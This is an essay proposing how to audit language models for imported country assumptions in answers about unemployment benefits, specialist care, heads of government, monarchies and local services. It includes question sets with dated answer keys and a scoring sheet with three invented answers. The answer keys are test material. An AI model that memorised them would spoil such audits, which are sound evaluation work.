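The classification also records only which actor dominates. The working paper *Classifying OECD Healthcare Systems* (Böhm, Schmid and colleagues, 2012) reports that patients paid 27.2% of health spending out of pocket in Portugal and 21.5% in Spain, yet both countries count as national health services alongside Sweden. A model that tells somebody in Lisbon to expect a bill may therefore be describing Portugal accurately. The spending figures date from 2008, so an auditor has to recheck them before relying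 on any country's place in the table.

### What existing tests measure

The closest published study to a test built on welfare types seems to be *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, 2026). It asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide a social budget among twelve areas, six times each for Spain and for Germany. On average the models gave pensions 15.3% of the Spanish budget and 14.1% of the German one, whereas the real share in Europe is roughly 40% to 45%. Only Claude changed its allocation much between the countries.

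Part of the shortfall comes from the task's design. The reference shares for pensions, health, families, unemployment, disability and housing already add up to between 85% and 102%, but the models also had to allocate money to education, justice and the environment. More importantly, the models were asked how a budget should look, which is a political judgement. A model could state Germany's pension spending correctly and still propose a different amount. Researchers could test for institutional assumptions by asking each model to estimate Germany's actual budget and checking whether its errors lean towards American spending.

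Research on health advice has come closer to measuring the problem but hasn't quite done so. *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark* (Hisada, Endo and colleagues, 2025) examined whether HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors, would work in Japan. A language model classified 82.1% of the conversations as directly usable and only 2.7% as unusable, because of differences in matters such as billing codes and prescription laws. But it classified over 60% of the grading criteria as needing local changes or not fitting Japan at all.

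A parent in Osaka may describe a child's fever just as a parent in Ohio would, but a good answer depends on which hotline exists and which drugs Japan has approved. If a translated test keeps its original grading criteria, a model can lose points for an answer that is correct for Japan. GPT-4.1 scored 0.446 in Japanese compared with 0.479 in English, and Hisada and colleagues attribute the drop partly to such mismatches. Their percentages describe the test, so they don't show how often models give Japanese patients advice meant for another country.

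Graders also need to know who is asking. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice* (2026) compares assessments of real conversations in four countries of the Global South, with and without the user's profile. Assessors could judge from the text alone how severe a harm would be, but they needed the profile to tell whether the advice posed any risk to that user. Graders presumably need to know the user's jurisdiction too. For example, advice to ask one's insurer for approval could seem sensible to a grader who didn't know that the patient lives in England.

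The audit by Ceron and colleagues measured American defaults in answers to 3,077 real questions, 760 of them about health. The overall rate of about 9% also covers questions about money, religion and many other topics, so it can't be used as the rate for health advice.

Most tests about benefits cover only one country. CitizenQuery-UK covers Britain, and *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) asked only about American benefits. The study gave Llama 3 and Qwen3 all the facts needed to decide whether a person qualified, and found that the answers changed with the identity of the person who wrote an earlier, unrelated conversation. Such tests can show that a model lacks knowledge of one country's system or treats people within it unfairly, but their scores don't show whether the model mistakes one country's system for another's.

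### Five ways to ask the same question

A test of imported assumptions needs several versions of each question, because a model can fail in one version and succeed in the next.

| Form | Example | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| No country named | "I've lost my job. What support can I get?" | Which country the model assumes |
| Country named | "I live in Denmark and I've lost my job. What support can I get?" | Whether it knows the right rules |
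| Country implied by a cue | "I've lost my job and my *a-kasse* hasn't replied. What support can I get?" | Whether it picks up the hint |
| False premise | "I live in Australia. How many weeks does my unemployment insurance last?" | Whether it corrects the user |
| Open explanation | "Why is health care so expensive?" | Whose system it treats as normal |

The first two versions should differ only in the country named. If the auditor also changes "lost my job" to "was made redundant", a difference between the answers could come from the British phrase.

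Cues vary in strength. *A-kasse*, the Danish word for an unemployment insurance fund, points to one country, but "my GP" fits Britain, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand, so a model that answers for Britain is guessing. In real use, a cue often comes earlier in the conversation than the question. Kearney and colleagues put a whole real conversation before each test question, and an auditor could do the same with a chat in which the user mentions the tram in Leipzig. Their results suggest that models may react to the way a person writes as well as to the place, so each cue should appear in conversations by several people.

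False-premise questions work best when the premise is true somewhere else. If a model accepts a benefit that exists nowhere, that shows only that the model is gullible. Australia has no unemployment insurance that lasts a set number of weeks, but Ohio does, so if a model answers a question about Australia with "up to 26 weeks", the source of the error is recognizable.

A model's answer to an open question can reflect American assumptions even when it contains no factual errors. Asked why health care is so expensive, a model may list insurers' overheads, hospital billing and drug prices, and never mention that most care in England is free to the patient at the time of use. But the question itself suggests the United States, because cost is a very American complaint. A fair set of questions would also include one that suggests Britain or Canada, such as "Why do I have to wait so long for an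 operation?" If the model assumes the United States for the first question and Britain for the second, it is inferring the country from the complaint, so its default country depends on which complaint the auditor chose.

### Sending assumptions the other way

If a model accepts American premises about Germany, it may have a US skew, or it may accept anything a user tells it. Reversed questions help to tell these apart. They carry a British or German assumption to the United States:

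- "I live in Ohio and I've been off sick for seven weeks. Which sickness fund takes over my wages?" In Germany the employer normally pays for the first six weeks of an illness and the sickness fund pays after that. The United States has no national sickness benefit, which is why it scored zero on Esping-Andersen's index. A correct answer says so and points to employer policies, the few state schemes and unpaid leave.
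- "I live in Ohio. How do I register with the GP practice for my area?" This is an ordinary question in England. Americans have no such registration, and most would look for a doctor who accepts their insurance.

This comparison could mislead because models contain a lot of information about the United States. They may reject false claims about it more easily than false claims about Germany, even if they have no bias towards American rules. Another set of questions should therefore apply British assumptions to Germany, for example "I live in Leipzig. How long will I wait for my GP to refer me to an orthopaedic surgeon?"

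Suppose a model accepts 40 of 100 premises that apply American rules to Germany, 10 of 100 that apply German rules to the United States, and 15 of 100 that apply British rules to Germany. The gap between 40 and 10 could reflect better knowledge of the United States. The gap between 40 and 15 is harder to explain that way, because both figures concern Germany. It suggests that the model favors American rules in particular, provided the two sets of premises are equally believable. If the British figure had been 38, the model would just know little about Germany or be too agreeable.

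### Losing a job in four countries

Each question needs a correct, dated answer from an official source. The answers below give the main rules as they stood in 2025 and leave out amounts because governments revise them too often. Before running the test, an auditor should check every row against the official source, copy the relevant passage and record the date.

The user asks: "I live in [country]. I'm 40, and my employer has let me go because business is slow. What support can I get?"

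| Country | Correct answer | Imported assumption to record | Official source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | People who have belonged to an *a-kasse* for at least a year and earned enough can normally claim from it for up to two years. Others may get means-tested help from the municipality. | Every employee has cover automatically, and a tax on employers pays for it (American) | Denmark's citizen portal |
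| Germany | People with at least 12 months of compulsory insurance in the past 30 can claim about 60% of their former net pay, or 67% if they have a child. At 40, this lasts 6 to 12 months. | Each federal state runs its own scheme, with a usual limit of 26 weeks (American) | The federal employment agency |
| Australia | JobSeeker Payment depends on income and assets. It requires no record of contributions, does not vary with the former wage, and has no fixed end date. | Past wages set the benefit, which stops after a certain number of weeks (American or German) | Services Australia |
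| United States | The user's state decides. Applicants generally need enough recent earnings and must have lost the job through no fault of their own. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks, some for fewer. | One national agency pays a fixed share of former pay for a year (German), or the worker must have joined a fund (Danish) | The Department of Labor and the state's own agency |

The American row is a control. If a model gives users in Ohio German rules as often as it gives users in Leipzig American ones, it is confusing the two countries, and calling it "US-centric" would be wrong.

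Some wrong answers in these rows don't come from another country's system. The auditor should record an ordinary factual error if the model says that German benefits require 24 months of insurance, or if an answer about Denmark leaves out the municipality. In the American row, a reply that asks which state the user lives in, or explains that the state matters, is correct.

### Seeing a specialist in four countries

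A test can have the user say that their knee has hurt for months and ask, "How do I get to see a specialist, and what will I pay?" The question about specialists is relevant because Böhm and colleagues' typology includes patients' access to doctors among the features that define how a country regulates health care.

| Place | Correct answer | Imported assumption to record | Official source |
|---|---|---|---|
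| England | A GP usually has to refer the patient. The National Health Service (NHS) makes no charge for the appointment. | The patient must check an insurer's network or make a payment at each visit (American) | The NHS website |
| Germany | Most people in a sickness fund can book directly with a specialist who treats fund patients, without a fee for the visit. | A GP must refer the patient first (British), or the fund has its own network (American) | The federal health ministry |
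| Canada | A family doctor or nurse practitioner usually refers the patient. The provincial or territorial plan pays. | A private insurer must approve the visit, or the patient owes a deductible (American) | The province's health ministry |
| United States | The patient's insurance plan decides. Some plans require a referral and others don't, and the price depends on the plan and on whether the specialist is in its network. | A national service arranges the visit free of charge (British) | The federal insurance marketplace and the plan itself |

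The second half of the question matters because England and Canada both usually require a referral, as do many American plans. An answer with only the advice "ask your family doctor" could therefore describe any of the three countries. The price doesn't distinguish England from Canada, so the auditor also has to check who is named as the payer. A Canadian answer should mention the province. The yes-or-no question about dismissal in Leipzig had the same problem, because several countries' rules led to "no".

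Germany needs the most careful answer key. Some patients have joined plans in which they agree to see a GP first, and around a tenth of the population has private insurance, which works differently. The parties that formed the government in 2025 also agreed to make the GP the normal first stop for everyone. Once a law requires this, "see your GP first" will be the correct answer for Germany rather than a British assumption, and a test with an undated key will mark up-to-date answers wrong.

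An outdated domestic rule can also be mistaken for a foreign one. Until the end of 2012, German patients paid ten euros for their first visit to a doctor in each quarter. A model that says patients in Germany pay at the doctor's may be repeating this old rule rather than an American one. The wording usually shows which, because the German fee was ten euros a quarter, while American patients pay per visit and the amount varies with their insurance plan.

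### When England stands for the United Kingdom

The health typology treats the United Kingdom as one country, but England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland each run their own health service, and Scotland has its own disability benefits. England has more than four fifths of the UK's population, so most text about "the UK" probably describes England. Models may therefore tell people in Scotland about English rules, much as they may tell people in Germany about American ones.

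Two more questions bring the set to ten:

- "I live in Glasgow. How much will I pay for my prescription?" The correct answer is nothing, because Scotland abolished NHS prescription charges in April 2011. The error to record is the English charge, or advice to buy the certificate with which patients in England pay for many prescriptions in advance. The Scottish government and NHS Scotland are the official sources.
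- "I live in Glasgow, I'm 40, and a long-term illness makes it hard for me to wash and dress. Which benefit should I apply for?" The correct answer is Adult Disability Payment, from Social Security Scotland, which has taken new claims throughout Scotland since August 2022. The error to record is Personal Independence Payment from the Department for Work and Pensions, which is where someone in Leeds would apply. Social Security Scotland is the official source.

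The prescription question contains the false premise that there is a price. An auditor can remove that premise by asking "Do I have to pay for my prescription?" and check whether the model then answers correctly. If it does, the model had learned the Scottish rule, and the wording of the original question caused the error.

Each question also needs a version that names only the United Kingdom. A good answer to "What does a prescription cost in the UK?" explains that England charges many patients and the other three nations don't. A model that gives only the English price makes the error of applying England's rules to the whole UK, even though the figure is right for most people who ask.

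Wales is a useful check on both questions because its prescriptions are free, as in Scotland, but its disability benefits are the same as England's. A model that has learned only that Scotland and Wales differ from England will send somebody in Cardiff to a Welsh disability agency that doesn't exist.

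## How can answers about monarchy, government and local councils be tested?

Nobody appears to have published an audit of what models assume about monarchies or local councils, so the questions below are a proposed test. The closest existing work doesn't test these assumptions directly. Wang and Suresh's prompts include constitutions and administrative complaints, but their main results pool all sixty topics. *LocalBench* (2025) has 14,782 questions about local knowledge, all of them about counties in the United States. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for the German public sector, points out that translating American questions wouldn't be enough.

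Most of the answers are in a constitution, so they are easier to look up than benefit rules. But a constitution can be a poor guide to who actually makes the decisions.

### Who chooses the leader, and who can remove one?

A head of government runs the country's administration, and a head of state represents the country. The American president is both. In most of Europe two people hold the jobs, and the head of state may be a monarch or a president with little power. Political scientists usually sort democracies by how the head of government gets the job and loses it:

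| Type | Who chooses the head of government | Who can end the job early | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential | Voters, for a fixed term | The legislature, normally only through impeachment for serious wrongdoing | United States, Brazil |
| Parliamentary | Parliament, by a vote or by the balance of its parties | A parliamentary majority, for any political reason | Sweden, Germany, Japan |
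| Semi-presidential | A directly elected president, who has to name somebody parliament will tolerate | Parliament, and in some countries the president too | France, Portugal |

France shows why semi-presidential systems need their own row. The National Assembly brought down governments in December 2024 and September 2025, and the president stayed in office both times. A model that treats France as a presidential system may not be able to explain how these governments fell without an election.

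Job titles are unreliable guides to a country's political system. South Africa's president is a parliamentary head of government, elected and removable by the National Assembly. Spain's prime minister is officially titled *Presidente del Gobierno*, so a model that writes "the president of Spain" may have translated too literally rather than assumed an American system. Switzerland doesn't fit any row, because its parliament elects the seven members of the government but can't dismiss them during their four-year term.

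Scholars mostly agree on the types of government but disagree about their effects. In *The Perils of Presidentialism* (1990), Juan Linz argued that presidential systems put democracy at risk because the president and the legislature can both claim a mandate from the voters, and the system has no rule for deciding which should prevail. He also argued that the fixed term makes it hard to replace a president who has failed. Donald Horowitz replied that Linz relied too heavily on Latin America and overlooked the parliamentary democracies that collapsed in Africa and Asia after independence. José Antonio Cheibub later argued that presidential democracies broke down more often because more of them had followed military dictatorships, which leave behind armies that are used to intervening in politics.

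An auditor therefore shouldn't mark a model wrong for agreeing or disagreeing with Linz. Unlike "Who can remove the prime minister of Japan?", the question "Are parliamentary systems more stable?" has no correct answer, only better and worse arguments.

### American features that travel badly

Six features of American government are likely to turn up in answers about countries that lack them. Each also exists, or nearly exists, in some other country, so an auditor can't identify errors just by searching the answers for words like "impeachment".

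| American feature | What many parliamentary countries have instead | Where a similar feature exists |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed term for the leader | The government lasts while parliament tolerates it, up to the next election | Norway's parliament has a fixed term, though its governments don't |
| Midterm elections | One general election settles both parliament and government | Argentina, the Philippines |
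| Impeachment to remove the leader | A vote of no confidence, which needs no accusation | South Korea, where the Constitutional Court makes the final decision |
| Government shutdowns | Last year's budget continues, or the government falls | Australia came close in 1975 |
| One written constitution | Several basic laws, or a mixture of laws and customs | Germany, Japan, Spain |
| Courts that strike down statutes | British courts can declare an Act incompatible with human rights, but it stays in force | Germany, Spain |

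Assuming that leaders serve fixed terms can produce wrong answers when one leaves early. In July 2026, Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister without a general election. According to ABC News' *Andy Burnham will become UK prime minister* (2026), the governing Labour Party had changed its leader, and the next election isn't due until 2029, though Burnham can call one sooner. An answer based on American assumptions might state that the deputy prime minister takes over automatically, or that Burnham is "serving out Starmer's term".

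*The Instrument of Government* (2024), an English translation of Sweden's central constitutional law, sets out how a prime minister can be removed. If the Riksdag, Sweden's parliament, declares that it no longer has confidence in the prime minister, its Speaker must discharge them, and nobody has to prove misconduct. The government can prevent the discharge by ordering an extra election within a week of the declaration, if the rules allow one at the time. Sweden has four fundamental laws, so a model that describes "the Swedish constitution" as a single document is repeating a common simplification, which may or may not reflect American assumptions.

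Shutdowns are the most distinctive of the six. Under section 134 of Spain's constitution, if parliament hasn't passed a budget by the start of the year, the previous one continues automatically. In Australia in 1975, the opposition used its Senate votes to block the government's funding. The governor-general, who represents the monarch, dismissed the prime minister, and the Senate approved the funding the same day, before the existing money ran out.

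Statements about the courts also need careful wording. In 2019 Britain's Supreme Court ruled that the government had unlawfully suspended Parliament and declared the suspension void. An auditor therefore shouldn't record "The Supreme Court overruled the prime minister" as an American assumption, because it is accurate. The claim that the court can strike down an Act of Parliament as unconstitutional, however, probably does reflect an American assumption.

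An outdated local rule can also be mistaken for an American one. *Constitutional Functions of the Monarchy*, by Hazell, Krunke and colleagues, describes a 2011 British law that usually required two thirds of MPs to vote for an early election. This was correct at the time of writing, but Parliament repealed the law in 2022. A model that still mentions two thirds has probably learned from older British texts, even though the same fraction appears in the American rules on impeachment and vetoes.

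### What does a monarch do when a new government forms?

"Monarchy" covers systems from one where the king takes no part in choosing the government to one where he chooses it himself. The table goes roughly from the monarchs with the least say in that choice to those with the most.

| Country | The monarch's part, according to official texts | Room for choice |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | None in the choice. The Speaker proposes a prime minister, the Riksdag votes, and the Speaker signs the appointment (chapter 6). | None |
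| Japan | The Emperor appoints the person whom parliament, the Diet, has designated (article 6). | None |
| Netherlands | The King appoints ministers by royal decree, which the prime minister countersigns (articles 43 and 48). | Practically none since 2012 |
| United Kingdom | No single text applies. By custom, the King appoints whoever is best placed to win the confidence of the House of Commons. | Practically none |
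| Australia | The governor-general appoints ministers (section 64). The constitution never mentions a prime minister. | Practically none in normal times |
| Spain | The King consults the parties and proposes a candidate, on whom the lower house votes (section 99). | A little, when no candidate has a clear majority |
| Malaysia | The King appoints a member of the lower house who "in his judgment" is likely to command a majority (article 43). | Some, when no party has a majority |
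| Jordan | The King appoints the prime minister and may dismiss him (article 35). | Wide |

Sweden's parliament, the Riksdag, has 349 members and rejects the Speaker's candidate for prime minister only if more than half of them, at least 175, vote against. If it rejects four proposals, voters elect a new Riksdag. In November 2021 Magdalena Andersson became prime minister with 101 votes in favour, 173 against and 75 abstentions. A model that says a Swedish prime minister needs a majority of the votes is wrong, although it is hard to tell which country that error comes from.

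The King of Sweden still has some ceremonial duties. He normally chairs the meeting where the old government hands over to the new one. He cannot be a minister or a member of the Riksdag, and he doesn't sign laws.

The correct answer about how a Dutch government is formed depends on the date. Until 2012 the monarch appointed the *informateur*, the person who finds out which parties could govern together. The House of Representatives then changed its own rules to take the lead, as it explains in *The formation process*. Party leaders now choose a "scout" straight after the election, and the House debates the result and can appoint an informateur. The King still swears in the ministers, and the House can ask for him to be kept informed. *Forming a new government*, from the Government of the Netherlands, describes the procedure as based mainly on unwritten law and custom, so most of it isn't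 in the constitution.

Sources describe the British King's role in appointing a prime minister in different ways. Bernama's *The British King's Role in Appointing a New Prime Minister* (2026) calls the appointment one of his few remaining personal prerogatives and says he isn't bound to follow ministers' advice, while ABC News says he has no political power. Both can be right, because the decision is formally his but custom almost always settles the result. An answer key should accept either account, but reject claims that the King may pick whomever he likes or that he plays no part.

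Spain's King has a slightly larger role, because he proposes a candidate for prime minister. In 2023 he first proposed Alberto Núñez Feijóo, whose party had won the most seats. The lower house voted Feijóo down, and Pedro Sánchez, whose party had come second, formed the government. A model would have been wrong to answer that the leader of the largest party becomes prime minister.

Malaysia's monarchy is unusual because it rotates. Nine of the country's states have their own hereditary rulers, who elect one of themselves as king for five years. No party held a majority for much of 2020 to 2022, so the King's judgment about who had enough support mattered a great deal.

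Checking answers against constitutional texts alone can mislead auditors, as Denmark shows. Article 3 of its constitution says that executive authority "shall be vested in the King". In the same chapter by Hazell, Krunke and colleagues, Krunke explains that lawyers now read "the King" in most articles as "the government". A model could therefore quote the article word for word and still wrongly conclude that the King runs Denmark.

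A strict reading of a constitution is sometimes correct, though. In 1998 a Danish ministry forgot to get the Queen's signature on a pensions bill within the required 30 days. The bill lapsed, and the government had to take it through parliament again. The signature is legally required, even if nobody expects the monarch to refuse it. An auditor needs both the constitutional article and an official or scholarly account of how it works today.

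### A president with a crown, or a country without elections

A model can make two opposite mistakes about monarchies. It may treat a ceremonial monarch as a president, for instance by saying that the King of Sweden can veto a law unless two thirds of parliament vote to override him. Or it may treat every monarchy as undemocratic, for instance by telling someone in Oslo that Norwegians can't choose who governs them.

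An auditor can test for two errors by asking a model the same question about several countries: "I live in [country]. Can voters replace the government at an election?" Voters can do so in Sweden but not in Saudi Arabia, which has no elected national parliament. In Jordan, voters elect the lower house of parliament, but the King appoints the prime minister and can dismiss him. A model that answers "no" for all three is treating monarchy as the opposite of democracy, and one that answers "yes" for all three seems to be treating every monarchy like Sweden's. Adding Belarus, a republic whose elections offer voters no real choice, shows whether the answers depend on a country having a king or on how its elections work.

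The test shouldn't score opinions on whether a country should have a hereditary head of state, because that is a political judgement. A model's answers may describe monarchy as outdated and still be correct about Norway's elections.

British practice is another likely import, at least in English, because so much English writing about kings and queens concerns Britain. Its signs are easy to miss, since an answer based on Britain will sound reasonable for any parliamentary monarchy:

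- British monarchs have not refused to approve a bill since 1708, and a model may extend this to Europe as a whole. In 2008 Grand Duke Henri of Luxembourg refused to approve a law on euthanasia, and parliament amended the constitution the following year so that laws no longer needed his approval.
- In Britain and the Netherlands the monarch reads out the government's plans at the opening of parliament. In Sweden the prime minister does it.
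- A British government that loses a vote of no confidence is expected to resign or call an election. In Spain and Germany, parliament can remove the head of government this way only by choosing a successor in the same vote.

A test that recorded only American assumptions would pass all three mistakes.

### Who runs the schools and the police?

Hesse and Sharpe (1991) divided local government in Western industrial countries into three groups. In the "Franco" group, which includes France, Italy and Spain, municipalities have a secure place in the constitution and mayors are important political figures, but central government closely controls many services. In the "Anglo" group, which includes Britain, Ireland and, with some qualifications, the United States, local authorities exist to provide services and have little legal protection from the government above them. In the "North and Middle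 European" group, which includes the Scandinavian countries and Germany, local authorities have secure legal status, provide a wide range of services and have considerable financial freedom.

The groups help an auditor choose countries, but they are too broad for an answer key. For example, the United States and Britain are in the same group, yet England has no school districts.

The Local Autonomy Index is more detailed, with eleven indicators such as the range of services that municipalities provide, their freedom to set taxes, and their protection against interference by higher levels of government. Ladner, Keuffer and Baldersheim (2016) introduced it for 39 European countries, and a later version covers 57 countries, including some outside Europe. The overall score is of little use here, because a country can score highly even if its municipalities have no say over the police. The separate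 indicators are more helpful. For example, an auditor testing answers about local taxes can choose two countries that differ sharply on fiscal autonomy.

Three services show the differences most clearly:

| Country | Public schools | Policing | Main local taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Mostly school districts with elected boards, under state law | City police departments, elected county sheriffs and state forces | Property tax, often with a local sales tax |
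| England | Academies, which national government funds directly, and schools that councils maintain | Regional forces, mostly under elected commissioners, whose posts the government plans to abolish in 2028 | Council tax, based on the value of the home |
| France | The state employs the teachers. Communes, departments and regions look after the buildings. | Two national forces, plus municipal police with narrower powers | Property tax |
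| Denmark | Municipalities | One national force | Municipal income tax, about 25% on average |
| Japan | Municipalities run most primary and lower secondary schools, and prefectures run most upper secondary ones | Prefectural forces, with national coordination | Inhabitant tax on income, and a tax on land and buildings |

Some good test questions can be drawn from the table without naming a country. For example, the American answer to "Who decides how much I pay towards local schools?" is the school district, through the property tax, and that answer would be wrong in the other four countries.

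Errors in Japan's row can be hard to trace. During the American occupation after the Second World War, Japan introduced elected school boards based on American ones. It abolished the elections in 1956, and mayors and governors now appoint the members with the consent of the local assembly. A language model that says Japanese voters elect their school boards may be applying an American rule or repeating the old Japanese one. The wording may not show which, so the auditor should record the answer as wrong but of uncertain origin.

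### Ten questions with their answers

These questions mainly use the named-country and false-premise forms described earlier. As with the benefit questions, an auditor should check and date the answers first.

| Question | Correct answer | Imported assumption to record | Official source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which party's primary chose Sweden's prime minister?" | None. Parties choose their own leaders. The Speaker proposes a prime minister, who takes office unless more than half of the Riksdag's members vote against. | The name or date of a primary, or a direct vote for prime minister (American) | *The Instrument of Government*, chapter 6 |
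| "What happens if the King of Sweden refuses to sign a law?" | The question doesn't arise, because he doesn't sign laws. The government promulgates them. | Parliament can override him with two thirds (American), or he signs as a formality (British) | *The Instrument of Government*, chapter 8 |
| "I live in Utrecht. After an election, who decides who tries to form a government first?" | The party leaders choose a scout, and the House of Representatives then takes charge. | The King invites the leader of the largest party (British) | The Dutch House of Representatives |
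| "I work for a ministry in Madrid. Will I be sent home unpaid if parliament hasn't passed a budget by 1 January?" | No. The previous budget continues automatically. | Unpaid leave during a shutdown (American) | Spain's constitution, section 134 |
| "How would Japan's parliament impeach the prime minister?" | It wouldn't. If the lower house passes a motion of no confidence, the cabinet must resign unless the house is dissolved within ten days. | The lower house brings charges and the upper house holds a trial (American) | Japan's constitution, article 69 |
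| "Which of his children will succeed the King of Malaysia?" | None automatically. The rulers of nine states elect the next king from among themselves. A child may inherit the throne of the King's own state. | The eldest child becomes king or queen of Malaysia (British) | Malaysia's constitution, article 32 |
| "I live in Ohio. If Congress rejects the president's budget, does the president have to resign?" | No. The president's term is fixed. If Congress doesn't approve the money in time, parts of the government may shut down. | The president must resign or call an election (British) | The US Constitution, articles I and II |
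| "I live in Leeds. Which school district sets the property tax for my son's school?" | None. National government provides most of the money for schools. The city council sets council tax, which mainly pays for other services. | A school district, an elected school board or a school levy (American) | The Department for Education and Leeds City Council |
| "I live in Lyon. Who runs the police here, and can I vote them out?" | Mainly the national police, under the interior ministry, whose local officials nobody elects. The mayor directs a municipal force with fewer powers. | An elected sheriff, or a police chief who runs all local policing for the mayor (American), or an elected commissioner (English) | The French interior ministry |
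| "I live in Aarhus. When does my school district elect its board?" | Denmark has no such districts. The elected municipal council runs the public schools, and parents elect representatives to the board of each school. | A date for a district-wide election, or a board that sets taxes (American) | Denmark's citizen portal |

The question about Ohio applies a parliamentary assumption to the United States. If a model says that the president must resign, it can't be assuming American institutions everywhere. This is also the only question in the set for which "shutdown" belongs in the answer.

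Six of the questions assume something that doesn't exist in the country concerned, such as a Swedish primary election or a school district in Leeds. Like the prescription question from Glasgow, each also needs a neutral version, such as "How did Sweden's prime minister get the job?"

Tests should also be fair to answers that compare institutions with similar functions. For example, an answer could say that the nearest thing Sweden has to a primary is a party congress, where delegates choose the leader. This comparison helps an American reader and is correct, provided the answer adds that the congress chooses the leader of one party and the Riksdag decides who governs.

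The question about Aarhus is difficult for the same reason. "School board" is a fair translation of the Danish *skolebestyrelse*, so a model that mentions elected school boards in Denmark isn't necessarily wrong. The auditor has to check whether the answer describes a board for one school, elected by parents, or a board for a whole district, elected by all residents.

### Liberals, conservatives and the other party

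A model can describe a country's institutions correctly and still misread its political labels. In the United States a "liberal" is someone on the left, but Australia's Liberal Party is the main party of the centre-right. Denmark's Venstre, whose name means "left", is also a centre-right liberal party. An auditor can ask a model "I'm voting in Australia for the first time. Are the Liberals on the left or the right?" and record the answer "left" as a likely American assumption.

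Some tests of political bias use the American meanings of "liberal" and "conservative". *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) covers only liberalism and conservatism in the United States, and acknowledges this limit. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) has models place the Democrats and Republicans on a seven-point scale from "extremely liberal" to "extremely conservative". This scale is reasonable for those two parties but has no obvious place for a party that wants lower taxes and easier access to abortion. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) avoids part of the problem by using parties' votes in three parliaments and placing the parties on two axes.

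Answers can also be checked for the assumption that a country has a two-party system. No Dutch party has ever won more than half the votes, as the Dutch House of Representatives notes in *Tasks of the informateur*, so an answer that describes "the governing party and the opposition party" in The Hague reflects that assumption. *From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (2026) covered a wide range of parties, testing 39 models on 4,788 official positions of 64 German parties.

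An auditor who asks about party positions should ask the model both to compare parties and to place each one on a scale. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (2026) tested seven models and found that they could order party positions but not place them. A model may therefore correctly identify which of two Swedish parties wants lower taxes but be unable to say where either stands on a scale.

*Beyond Western Politics*, by Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), most directly compares an American party system with a non-Western one. They gave six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus, pairs of sentences about parties and leaders from the United States and India. The sentences in each pair differed almost only in the name of the party or leader, and the models had to choose the "more logically plausible" one. Half the pairs used ordinary descriptions, and half used extreme ones, such as accusations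 of embezzlement.

The models linked the Democrats with positive statements 600 times and negative ones 43 times, and the Republicans with positive statements 48 times and negative ones 580 times. In India, the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) received the most associations of both kinds. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the sharper American divide reflects the dominance of Western text in the training data.

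The number of parties is another possible explanation for some of the difference between the American and Indian results. Every American comparison is between the same two parties, so a small but consistent preference for one produces a lopsided total. The Indian comparisons include at least three parties, which spreads the choices out. A fairer test would compare only the BJP and its main national rival, the Indian National Congress.

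The headline "bias rates" of over 91% also need care, because a model counted as biased if it made a consistent choice instead of refusing, and most of the pairs had no correct answer. The rates therefore show that models will pick an option when the format requires it, but not how they would answer a voter's open question. The results also concern political judgement, so they can't show whether a model can correctly explain how India forms a government. To test that, an auditor could ask "I live in Delhi. When do I vote for prime minister?" and check whether the answer explains that Indians elect members of parliament, whose support decides who becomes prime minister.

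## How should the answers be scored and the results compared?

Putting these questions to several models produces hundreds of answers, and marking each one right or wrong would discard most of the information in them. An answer can name the right country and still include a rule from another country. It can also describe the wrong country but label that country so clearly that nobody would act on the answer.

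### A scoring sheet

For each answer, the auditor fills in six entries:

| Entry | What to record |
|---|---|
| Main country | The country whose institutions the answer uses, named or only implied, or "none" |
| Other countries | Every other country the answer mentions |
| Scope | Whether the answer states which country its advice is for, and whether it does so before the advice or only at the end |
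| Location | Whether the model asked where the user lives |
| False premise | Corrected, accepted or not applicable |
| Would the advice fail? | What would go wrong for a particular user who followed it, and which country's rule the wrong step matches, if any |

The last entry has to be filled in for a particular user, because advice that works in Ohio can fail in Leipzig. If the question names no country, the auditor should choose a few users before reading the answers and fill in the entry for each.

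Here are three invented answers. A and B reply to "I've just been dismissed. What can I do?" C replies to the user in Australia who asks how many weeks unemployment insurance lasts.

- Answer A (invented): "Your employer doesn't need a reason to let you go. If you suspect discrimination, you can file a charge with the EEOC."
- Answer B (invented): "It depends on where you live. In Germany you normally have three weeks to go to the labour court, while in most of the United States an employer needs no reason. Which country are you in?"
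- Answer C (invented): "In Australia it lasts up to 26 weeks. Apply through Services Australia as soon as you can."

| Entry | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main country | United States, implied by the EEOC, its job discrimination agency | None | Australia |
| Other countries | None | Germany, United States | None |
| Scope | Not stated | Stated with each rule | Stated first |
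| Location | Not asked | Asked | Already known |
| False premise | Not applicable | Not applicable | Accepted |
| Would the advice fail? | In Leipzig, yes, because the user could miss the court deadline. In Ohio, no. | No, in either place | Partly. The application would reach the right agency, but the user would expect payments to stop after 26 weeks, which is an American limit. |

Recording only an answer's main country isn't enough. An audit that did so would find nothing wrong with Answer C, because it names Australia and the right Australian agency.

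### What counts as right when the user names no country?

An auditor could accept four kinds of reply to a question that names no country. The model could ask where the user lives, state which country its answer covers, compare several countries, or answer for the country the user most likely lives in. The choice can reverse a ranking of models, as the results from Wang and Suresh show. These are the percentages of English answers that would pass when the models had no system prompt:

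| What counts as right | American-made models | Chinese-made models |
|---|---|---|
| An answer for the likeliest country, if that is the United States | 29.2 | 16.1 |
| A comparison of several countries | 35.0 | 61.1 |
| Either a comparison or general principles | 69.6 | 74.4 |

The American-made models score higher only if the auditor gives credit for a good guess. The comparison result also depends on the prompt. When the system prompt asked for a direct, concise answer, the American-made models compared countries slightly more often than the other models did (29.2% to 26.7%).

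The ranking of individual models also depends on the scoring rule. Gemini 3 Flash, which gave the most American answers in English of the four American-made models, would rank first if the auditor rewarded guessing the likeliest country and last if the auditor counted every American answer as a failure. The labels don't record whether a model asked which country the user meant or stated which country its answer covered, so they can't be used to rank models on either.

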